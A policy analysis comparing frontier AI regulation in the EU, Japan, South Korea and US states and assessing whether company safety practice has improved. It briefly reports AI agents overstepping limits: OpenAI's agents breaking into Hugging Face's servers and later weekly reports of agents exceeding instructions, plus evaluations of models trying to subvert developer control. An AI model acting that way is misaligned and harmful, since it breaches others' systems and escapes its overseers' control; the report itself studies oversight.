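- **Set a floor.** SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least equivalent.

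Unlike the chemicals system, the Hiroshima process has no approved testers, common test methods or inspections. The OECD, which has run that system for decades, states that taking part in the Hiroshima process is not compliance with, or equivalent to, any other framework. Because it publishes everything companies submit, it also tells them to leave out confidential and sensitive information. A useful evaluation of how much a model helps with biological weapons consists largely of details that nobody should publish. Even an honest and careful Hiroshima report is therefore a poor substitute for what the AI Office can request.

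The immediate danger to European rules is small because the AI Act does not oblige the AI Office to accept a Hiroshima report. Japan is more exposed. The working group's outline of 18 November would require developers to report serious harm and to answer government requests for information. A yearly public report could reasonably count towards the periodic risk report that Anthropic suggested. If it also counted as an answer to the government's questions after an incident, companies could use it to avoid the penalty in Japan's new law.

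Google's request to Japan shows how the details of reporting rules could lower standards. The company wanted Japan to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage there. The EU's code also covers the theft of a model's weights, which developers must report within days even if nobody has yet misused them. If one report had to serve both places and governments chose Google's trigger, European regulators would not hear about thefts until they had caused serious damage. If governments chose the EU's trigger, Japan would get early warnings that it cannot now require.

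Someone would have to decide such questions and keep the answers up to date. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the G7's digital ministers discussed the safety of frontier AI on 20 October 2026, and that a high-level expert group was one of the options. An evaluation acceptable to the United States, the EU and Japan, which all take part in the G7, would probably be stricter than anything Japan has now, but it might be weaker than what the AI Office can already demand. The EU would lose nothing by joining if it kept the right to ask for more, but then developers would not have the single evaluation that Anthropic wants.

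## Are strict regimes softening, or soft regimes hardening?

The EU and Japan are both easing the rules for ordinary users of AI while keeping or adding binding duties for a few developers. In July 2026 the EU postponed the large part of its AI Act that covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but kept its rules for frontier developers on schedule. In November a Japanese government panel outlined the country's first penalties for AI companies. Japan is planning duties only for providers of the most capable models, and is looking for laws to relax so that everyone else can use AI more easily.

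### What the EU delayed and what it kept

Most of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software and medical devices, were to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package that would also amend EU privacy and cybersecurity laws. Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the package and fast-tracked them so that they could take effect before 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, or the "AI Omnibus", entered into force on 27 July 2026. Negotiations on the rest of the package continue.

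| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (hiring, education, policing, migration) | Moved the duties to 2 December 2027 | Softer for 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products (medical devices, aviation equipment) | Moved the duties to 2 August 2028 | Softer for a time |
| Machinery | Removed it from the products that must meet the full high-risk rules; separate legislation will set its AI rules | Softer |
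| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must support it and no longer have to ensure it | Softer |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on sale until 2 December 2026 | Softer for four months |
| Prohibited uses | Added AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | Stricter |
| The AI Office | Extended its supervision to some systems that developers build on their own models, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | Stricter |
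| General-purpose models | Left their duties on schedule | Unchanged |

The imaginary San Francisco company still has to test its model, protect it and report serious incidents. On 2 August, as planned, the Commission gained the power to fine it. The AI Office may now also supervise the company's chat app, because the company built the app on its own model. That could weaken supervision in practice, because each new task will leave the small office less time to check frontier models unless it hires more people.

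### Why the EU delayed

A softer EU law counts as dilution only if lighter rules abroad caused the change. The amending regulation attributes part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. White & Case likewise says the delay gives businesses time to understand standards, guidelines and assessment procedures, "many of which are still being developed".

The changes support this explanation. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which rely on harmonised standards, but left alone the duties for general-purpose models, which rely on a code of practice that was ready in July 2025. The new dates also fit, since the standards bodies plan to publish their cybersecurity standard in January 2027 and their logging standard that May, which leaves companies about six months before the December deadline.

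Late standards explain only part of the Omnibus. Lawmakers also weakened the duty to train staff, which doesn't require a technical standard, and extended lighter paperwork and penalties to more medium-sized companies. A general wish to reduce the burden on business probably explains these changes better. Even where standards were late, the EU had an alternative to waiting, because the Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications.

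American pressure is another possible cause. *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026), a commentary in the research bulletin of the Japanese manufacturer Asahi Kasei, interprets the proposed delay as a concession to the US government and to large American and European technology companies, which had objected that strict rules hold back innovation. It does not link the decision to a particular threat or offer, so it does not establish coercion.

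The content of the Omnibus also suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. Washington objects mainly to how European technology law treats American firms, and the rules for frontier models single those firms out most, because nearly all Western developers of these models are American. The EU kept those rules and gave the AI Office, which enforces them, more to supervise. The high-risk delay benefits the many American companies that sell hiring or education software in Europe, but it also benefits their European competitors. Pressure from Washington might still affect how strictly the AI Office later enforces the rules against American developers, which would not be visible in the legal text.

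Competition with laxer countries is the least supported explanation for the delay. High-risk duties apply to systems sold or used in the EU, so a software company couldn't escape them by moving to Osaka. European businesses that use AI could still complain that rivals elsewhere have lower costs, since a Frankfurt bank that screens borrowers with AI would face duties that a Tokyo bank does not. But lawmakers worried about this would more likely compare Europe with the United States or China than with Japan. Japan's AI Promotion Act had been fully in force for less than three months when the Commission proposed the delay, too little time to have drawn business away.

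On this evidence, late standards determined which duties the EU postponed and roughly for how long, and pressure within the EU for simpler rules explains most of the other changes. Nothing connects the Omnibus to Japan's soft law. Showing that Japan diluted European rules would require a record of European officials or lobbyists citing Japan's example, or of a company credibly threatening to move there.

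### How Japan got from advice to penalties

Japan hoped that other governments would copy its light approach. In its summary of the 2025 Act, the Cabinet Office speaks of building a legal system that would become a model for the world. As of April 2026, Japan's guidelines for AI businesses covered overseas companies that provided AI services in Japan, but they still carried no fines or mandatory standards and encouraged each company to choose measures that suited its circumstances (Clifford Chance, 2026).

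The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already raised the possibility of fines and stronger enforcement under the Act in a white paper released on 19 May, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). The white paper also proposed more protection for the rights of writers and artists, so weapons and cyberattacks may not have been the party's main concern.

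On 14 July Japan's cabinet adopted a new national strategy, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which has a section on "Leading AI Governance". The plan commits the government to actively and continually reviewing Japan's AI Act and related rules, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers pointed out in *日本のAI法制* (2026). The Act already provides for such a review and directs the government to consider international trends in doing so.

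In October Japan's government began to loosen and tighten at the same time. A new council under the chief cabinet secretary met on 22 October and listed the review of the Act among its topics, 日本時事新聞 reported, while the government gave companies until 30 October to name regulations that hindered AI. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that by early December the government planned to go through more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make AI easier to use. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting of the working group on the Act on 28 October that simply arguing over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough (日本時事新聞).

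### What the November outlines would require

The working group first decided what hard law could leave out. At its second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a grid with four boxes, according to 日本時事新聞. It separated AI above a certain level of capability from all other AI, and a few specified risks from the rest. Officials saw a strong need for hard law only where highly capable AI posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three boxes.

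The outline of 18 November filled in the specified risks. They are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system that seriously disrupts society. The outline, as 日本時事新聞 described it, would put five things into law:

- Providers must take measures to keep their AI safe from these risks.
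- They must report serious harm, and must answer when the government demands information.
- The government may recommend safety measures to a provider and then order them.
- Providers that break the reporting duty or disobey an order face penalties.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, gets a larger role.

The government panel above the working group outlined a similar bill on 27 November. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) relays examples of the bill's safety measures from Kyodo, a Japanese news agency. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own. People and firms that only use AI would face no penalty.

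The first of these examples could give Japanese users protection that European law doesn't guarantee, because the EU's rules give developers little reason to check refusals in Japanese. Giving a Japanese official the power to demand the results of such a check and order a fix would add to frontier safety. The second example resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and developers would probably fix it once for the whole model.

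The proposed penalties are weaker than Europe's because they are indirect. The working group considered it inappropriate to punish companies directly for what they do or fail to do in developing and using AI. Under the outline, if a company neglected its safety measures, the government would first recommend improvements, then order them, and punish the company only if it disobeyed the order.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose safety measures cost a company 3 and the government has a 40% chance of noticing if they are missing. Under direct penalties, a company caught without them would have to pay the 3 plus a fine of 6. Skipping the measures would therefore cost 3.6 on average (40% of 9), so the company takes them from the start. Under indirect penalties, the company can wait for an order and then pay the 3 without a fine. Waiting costs 1.2 on average, which is less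 than taking the measures at the start. The company would still have other reasons to take care in advance, such as its reputation, its customers and European fines. To the extent that European fines motivate it, Japan would continue to free-ride even with penalties in its law.

Indirect penalties are better suited to getting information. The Japanese government complained that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries, and under the new law a company would be acting illegally if it ignored a demand for a report. Developers already test their models for Europe and California, so the government mainly lacks the results.

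### Which companies Japan's law would reach

The 18 November outline explicitly addresses foreign firms, which the 2025 Act doesn't mention. It says the rules should naturally cover overseas services that people use to a certain extent in Japan. 日本時事新聞 reported that the group chose domestic use as a criterion partly so that companies could tell whether the law applied to them. The rules would largely spare Japanese firms that only build another company's AI into their own products, since the original provider would already have to secure it.

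The group has not said how capable a model must be. Its documents compare the computing thresholds in European and Californian law. But one member argued that developers will need less computing power in future and that officials should also measure what models can do.

This design leaves gaps. The duties apply to companies that provide a service, so they would probably not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, as may also be true in the EU. They might also not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service in Japan. Group members raised the problem of open-weight models from unknown developers at the first meeting. A model with few Japanese users could also be dangerous to Japan, since an attacker needs only one account.

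### The reported fine of 100 million yen

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology news site, reports penalties of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) in fines and up to a year in prison, along with on-site inspections. It cites no source for these numbers. According to 日本時事新聞, the 18 November outline gives neither the type of penalty nor a maximum, and the Kyodo and Jiji Press accounts of the 27 November outline mention no amount. The 100 million yen figure therefore has no traceable primary source, although it could turn out to be right.

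If the figure is right, the maximum fine would be roughly a hundredth of the €60 million that the hypothetical company could face in the EU, and a little below California's limit of $1 million per violation. The company would then worry more about a government order than the fine, particularly if the order could restrict its service.

The government has not yet submitted a bill. Jiji Press reported that the government wants to finalise the text early and send it to the Diet, which Faisal expects to happen in the ordinary session of 2027, usually opening in January. The size of the penalty, the capability threshold and the institute's role are undecided, and ministries, companies and legislators will have a chance to narrow them.

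### What the companies asked for

Officials heard from six companies on 11 November, but the submissions from OpenAI's Japanese arm and the Tokyo developer Sakana AI are not public. Google argued against a rigid approach to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose pre-release obligations, 日本時事新聞 reported. Google also wanted any incident reporting to match the existing system for cyber incidents, so that companies would not have to report the same event twice.

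The outline follows some of this. It lists no test or approval that a company must complete before launch, and it says that reporting should not duplicate other laws. But it goes further than Google's proposal that companies should have to share information only after serious damage. The outline calls it indispensable for the government to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or might occur. A theft of model weights could plausibly count as a case where serious harm might occur, though the details of the reporting duty are not yet settled.

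Google also asked that safety standards apply to every company, regardless of its size, its country of origin, or whether it publishes its model weights. This would benefit Google commercially by putting the same duties on Chinese developers and small competitors. But it would also close the open-weight gap, so Google's commercial interest doesn't make it a bad idea.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group, asked for rules that apply the same way wherever a company or its servers are located, arguing that otherwise only domestic firms would bear the burden. It also wanted the government to request only the information it needs and avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. SB Intuitions was asking Japan to bind its foreign rivals, whereas in a simple race to the bottom a domestic company would have asked for lighter rules. Carmakers in Vogel's account of the California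 effect had similar reasons for accepting tougher limits elsewhere, although they had already paid for their cleaner cars. Anthropic Japan went furthest, supporting binding rules for the most advanced developers and mutual recognition of evaluations.

### Why Japan turned

The working group gave its own reasons in the outline: worries about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected AI behaviour had grown since the start of 2026, the EU and California had imposed duties on developers, and some companies had refused to cooperate with the government's inquiries.

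Foreign law alone cannot explain the change by 2026, because Japanese experts had known about the European rules for years. The Cabinet Office's English version of the 2024 report behind the Act describes the EU's duties on general-purpose models, including evaluations and incident reports for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, as well as the voluntary commitments of American developers. Japan chose soft law after the report had described these rules.

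The models' capabilities changed first. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking skill, and the white paper from Japan's ruling party followed in May. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The EU could not fine a developer until August, so Japan had no record of European enforcement to learn from when its ruling party began to talk of penalties. Every government saw the same models at the same time, so this looks more like a shared reaction to them than like policy spreading from one country to another.

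In December 2024 Japan's expert panel wanted legal regulation only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, as Jiji Press reported. Companies that ignored inquiries met that condition. Members of the working group also thought that Article 16 of the Act, which lets the state investigate, was only partly effective. It presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed, so officials debated whether they could demand a report when harm was only possible (日本時事新聞). This fits the learning mechanism, except that Japan was learning from the failure of its own law rather than from experience abroad.

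European and Californian law probably had most effect on the form of the proposal. Officials compared foreign thresholds and fines, and the outline calls for rules compatible with those abroad to spare global companies extra work. A developer that already reports incidents in Brussels and Sacramento would struggle to argue that it cannot do so in Tokyo. Newman and Posner expect foreign templates to help people who already want reform at home, which fits this case. Two members of the seven-person working group, the lawyers 殿村 and 岡田, had worked on the 2024 draft of binding rules for frontier models that the government did not adopt. They could now cite foreign laws and much more alarming models, and uncooperative companies had frustrated the government.

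Coercion explains little of Japan's move toward penalties. No foreign government is known to have pressed Japan to adopt them, and the US government preferred voluntary commitments at home. Competition for developers would have kept Japan's law soft, although it may explain why the proposed duties are so narrow. The outline repeats that promoting research and competitiveness remains national policy.

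Japan might have moved towards penalties even if the EU had never passed the AI Act, because it would have faced the same models and the same refusals. But it would have had fewer foreign examples to cite, and the hypothetical company could have objected more convincingly that no other country asked for such reports. The evidence isn't enough to separate these influences further. The cabinet could also still change course before it submits a bill.

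### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's science ministry promised a grace period for the AI Framework Act, so the first fine could come no earlier than January 2027. The maximum fine is so small that the grace period barely affects a frontier developer's finances. The delay matters more to small Korean firms that are still working out what the law requires.

Members of South Korea's National Assembly are already trying to change the AI Basic Act. They proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real and that the current law has no separate system for them. Another would make companies set limits in advance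 on what AI agents may do. Two others would ease the rules, one by dropping the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing such as colour correction, and the other by confirming that developers may train on data that isn't personal.

The bills had not become law when 안 wrote, and most such proposals in any parliament never do, but they follow the European and Japanese pattern of looser rules for everyday use and tighter ones for powerful models. Korea is also ahead of the EU on duties for sensitive fields such as healthcare, which took effect almost two years before the EU's postponed high-risk duties will apply.

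New York's RAISE Act shows that copying another US state's law can lower a standard as well as spread it. The legislature passed its first version in June 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53 that September, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. New York's governor signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways, including a shorter deadline for incident reports.

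Illinois followed in July 2026 and went beyond California by adding independent audits. Both states acted even though the Trump administration had objected to states making their own AI rules, according to the Asahi Kasei commentary. Copying another state's law has few drawbacks. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can adapt it for New York, and New York and Illinois have fewer frontier developers to lose than California does. The states can hardly have copied SB 53 because it worked, since New York's governor signed that state's law before SB 53 took effect and Illinois acted only six months after it did. Emulation and the convenience of a ready text are more likely reasons.

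### Should poorer countries copy Europe?

Japan can choose its own rules and still expect OpenAI to sell there. Smaller and poorer countries have less choice, and some critics think they should resist the European model. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. It argues that the EU uses market access and trade to make other countries adopt its rules without giving them a say, and that compliance costs protect large Western companies from local competitors.

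ITIF's main evidence comes from the GDPR. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country only after the Commission decides that its protection is adequate, meaning "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Japan had to accept supplementary rules for European data to get such a decision. Only two of the sixteen decisions in operation, those for Argentina and Uruguay, went to countries in the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had all adopted GDPR-style laws without getting a decision, so they bore the costs without the main reward. One study that ITIF cites found that digital trade rose by up to 14% among countries that received one.

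The evidence that copying causes harm is weaker. ITIF cites a study in which data restrictions reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The EU adopted the GDPR only in April 2016, so much of that period had passed before anyone could have copied its final text. The study may well show that restricting data is expensive, but it doesn't measure the cost of following Europe. ITIF also cites Kenya, which based its 2019 data law heavily on the GDPR and whose open-data service later went offline, but ITIF itself also blames unclear responsibilities and a lack of resources.

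Unlike EU data protection law, the AI Act has no adequacy decisions. A Kenyan company can sell an AI product in France if the product meets the Act's requirements, regardless of Kenyan law, so Kenya gains no extra market access by copying the Act. This removes much of the coercion ITIF describes, along with one of the best reasons to copy.

ITIF recommends that these countries reject wholesale adoption of EU-style AI rules, build flexible frameworks of their own and cooperate regionally. This is sensible advice for high-risk systems, because the EU-style duties would fall on local start-ups and on regulators that don't yet exist. The advice is weaker for duties aimed only at frontier developers, since a Kenyan law modelled on Japan's outline would hardly affect Kenyan start-ups. But Kenya would have little leverage, because a developer might leave a small market rather than answer its regulator.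 Such a country may do best to free-ride on model-level safety and spend its limited money on protections that developers can switch off locally, such as user checks. If many countries acted together, as ITIF's call for regional cooperation would allow, they might also be able to require reports.

Almada and Radu (2024) give a warning similar to ITIF's, but for almost the opposite reason. ITIF thinks European rules are too demanding, while *The Brussels Side-Effect* argues that the AI Act protects fundamental rights too little and that its success abroad would spread this weakness. Their argument starts from the fact that the EU cannot pass a general law just to protect fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law.

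Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty lift, but works badly for harms to rights that can't be quantified or that build up from many small acts. If hiring software ranks applicants from one district slightly lower, a single ranking may harm an applicant very little, but thousands of employers using the software could shut a whole neighbourhood out of good jobs. Almada and Radu also point out that providers have to turn abstract legal requirements into software, and that private standards bodies with little public participation help define what those requirements mean.

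A country that copies the EU's AI Act also copies its gaps. Almada and Radu add that the EU was pressing for a Council of Europe treaty on AI modelled on the Act, which could have removed another way to fix them. The EU would then have spread the wording of its law at the expense of the values behind it.

This argument is serious, but its strength depends on what the copying country would otherwise have done. In Europe the Act applies alongside the GDPR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which cover part of what it misses. A country with comparable protections loses little by adding the Act. Almada and Radu also acknowledge that states can legislate on rights directly. The danger is greatest where a government copies the Act, regards AI as dealt with and drops plans for a stronger rights law. The strict regime would then weaken rules abroad, which would be a kind of dilution.

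The side effect is smaller for frontier developers, since likelihood and severity suit cyberattacks better than discrimination, though any figure for loss of human control is largely guesswork. The Omnibus makes the problem worse for rights because it postponed the chapter containing most of the Act's safeguards for job applicants, migrants and people under police investigation. Until December 2027, a country that adopts the high-risk rules with immediate effect will be enforcing duties that do not yet apply in the EU.

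## Has frontier safety practice risen or fallen under this mix?

Laws on frontier AI have changed a lot since 2024. Whether companies have become more careful is a separate question, and outsiders can see only part of the answer. Six kinds of evidence exist:

- Published safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Anyone can compare one version with the next, but a framework records only what a company intends to do.
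- Evaluations that companies report when they release a model. Companies choose which results to include.
- The access that companies give to outside assessors. Assessors often publish their terms, which makes this easier to check than most company claims.
- Incident reports. The EU's AI Office keeps the ones it receives confidential, and a rise in public ones could mean more accidents or more openness.
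- Security. Outsiders can see almost nothing of the effort companies put into protecting model weights.
- Decisions to delay or withhold a model. A company may announce these, but a model that it quietly drops leaves no record.

### What the scorecards show

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the American nonprofit published in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Five of the nine companies also answered a questionnaire. The institute could not verify what companies told it. It also campaigns for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor grades of December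 2025 on a lack of regulation.

The table compares the July grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and in the first edition (2024). The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for the top and bottom companies.

| Developer | Overall, 2024 | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, Dec 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
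|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China, formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Not graded | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not graded | D | F | F | F |
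| Mistral (France) | Not graded | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's overall grade rose and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. A change of one step on this scale means little, because the institute also added two indicators, on incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. Reviewers judging whether a company's testing is adequate may also grade the same testing lower once models become more dangerous. The gap between the top three and everyone else is more reliable, because it appears in both recent editions.

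Mistral finished last even though it is based in the EU and signed the EU's code of practice, so signing the code did not by then guarantee good practice. We can conclude little from this about whether European law works, because the evidence ends two months before the Commission could fine any provider of a general-purpose model.

Reviewers put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far ahead on evaluations. All three document how they try to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by testing versions that don't refuse harmful requests. Meta had run more tests than before. xAI had no data on whether its model could do AI research, and reviewers found little to assess at Mistral or the three Chinese companies. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its own evaluations.

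None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and got credit for its incident response and some precautions for internal use, while Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute attributed all three ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which includes binding national laws, rather than to the companies' own safety leadership. If that is right, EU or Japanese policy has had little to do with the care these companies take.

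Outside testers also treat Chinese models differently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations from 2024 and 2025 done in partnership with the developer, all of OpenAI or Anthropic models. The three it lists without any company involvement, all from 2025, were of models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. METR could test the Chinese models because anyone can download them, but it could not see how their developers had trained or monitored them.

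### More frameworks, weaker promises

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework that tied dangerous capabilities to safeguards, its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

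Law cannot explain why companies began adopting safety frameworks in 2023, because no strict regime required them then. Imitation between companies is a better explanation. But law helps explain why the frameworks have since become fuller. The Future of Life Institute links the latest updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the EU and the United States. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, so Meta can no longer simply withdraw its own.

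The promises inside the frameworks have become weaker. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned a commitment to protect model weights from theft by foreign states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously planned for strict safeguards, which it could relax if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. It now plans for modest safeguards and adds stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

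Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but later became more positive. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models if they pose significant extra risk, and to make a significant effort to match any rival with more effective safeguards at similar cost. Williams and Freund worried most that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to promise less without becoming more transparent.

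Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The best explanation is therefore competition between firms, along with the lack of a US federal law that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Nothing suggests that soft law abroad, including Japan's, played a part.

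Strict law could in theory have encouraged the retreat, because California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which makes ambitious promises legally risky. But Anthropic had already moved its Californian duties into a separate document in December 2025, so its older policy probably carried little of that risk. Its February announcement described the laws of California, New York and the EU as a success for its policy, because they now required the kind of framework it had wanted others to adopt.

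In the July index, reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause, and one noted that all the developers' frameworks relax if competitors do less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted these changes as voluntary safety eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

The retreat began before Anthropic's change in February. OpenAI added its clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic broadened its own escape clause in the second version of its policy, which the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to October 2024. Both changes came before the EU or California had binding duties in force for these companies, which is further evidence that competition drove the retreat.

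### Models held back

Companies that weakened their safety promises did not always become less cautious. In April 2026, two months after dropping its implied promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. No law required this, but Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, since a limited release to chosen partners still brought in business and goodwill.

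The US Commerce Department ordered the next restriction in June, when it had Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department relied on export controls, which are binding law but not AI safety law. A country with non-binding AI rules can therefore still force a model off the market if it has other legal powers and the developer is based there. Neither the EU nor Japan had that power over Fable 5 in June, because the Commission could not yet enforce its rules and Japan's Act has no such provision.

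### The July incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the strongest single piece of evidence that safety practice was inadequate. It is weaker evidence that practice had declined, because earlier models might not have been capable of such an attack even if developers had watched them less closely.

The incident did expose a weakness in when companies test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release, and that tests at that stage could not have caught this behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. The Future of Life Institute's index, published the same month, had found a related problem at OpenAI, which disclosed that outside testing of its model was "only completed after some period of broad internal use".

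Strict law had little chance to prevent the intrusion. The EU's duties cover risks from a model's development, but the Commission gained its power to fine only in August. California's law was in force and requires large developers to manage risks from internal use, but largely by methods they choose themselves. Competition may have hurried OpenAI, but no public evidence establishes that. Other incidents followed. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions had appeared every week or two since late August.

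### Outside assessors move in

The clearest improvement is that outside assessors have gained more access since 2024. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given the American and British government institutes, METR and two other organisations early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. That exercise examined companies as well as individual models, and took place months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

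In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, Сизов reports.

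The results so far are mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that only assessed itself would have had little reason to publish that doubt.

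OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and their terms are narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
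- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he welcomes the choice of assessors. He quotes one limit, which bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so.

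Some critics doubt that such arrangements can work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that they are socially close to the people they assess, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The comparison would hold better if a law gave METR its access.

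The new access has several causes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it in a September essay calling for companies to pace AI development, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI on 12 September. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House's voluntary commitment to independent audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the company's promise and the White House accord, while OpenAI credits the accord, according to Mowshowitz. The incidents best explain the timing, because they had strengthened calls for outside checks. Competition then pushed toward more safety, because OpenAI matched a rival's promise, and American soft law gave the promises a common form.

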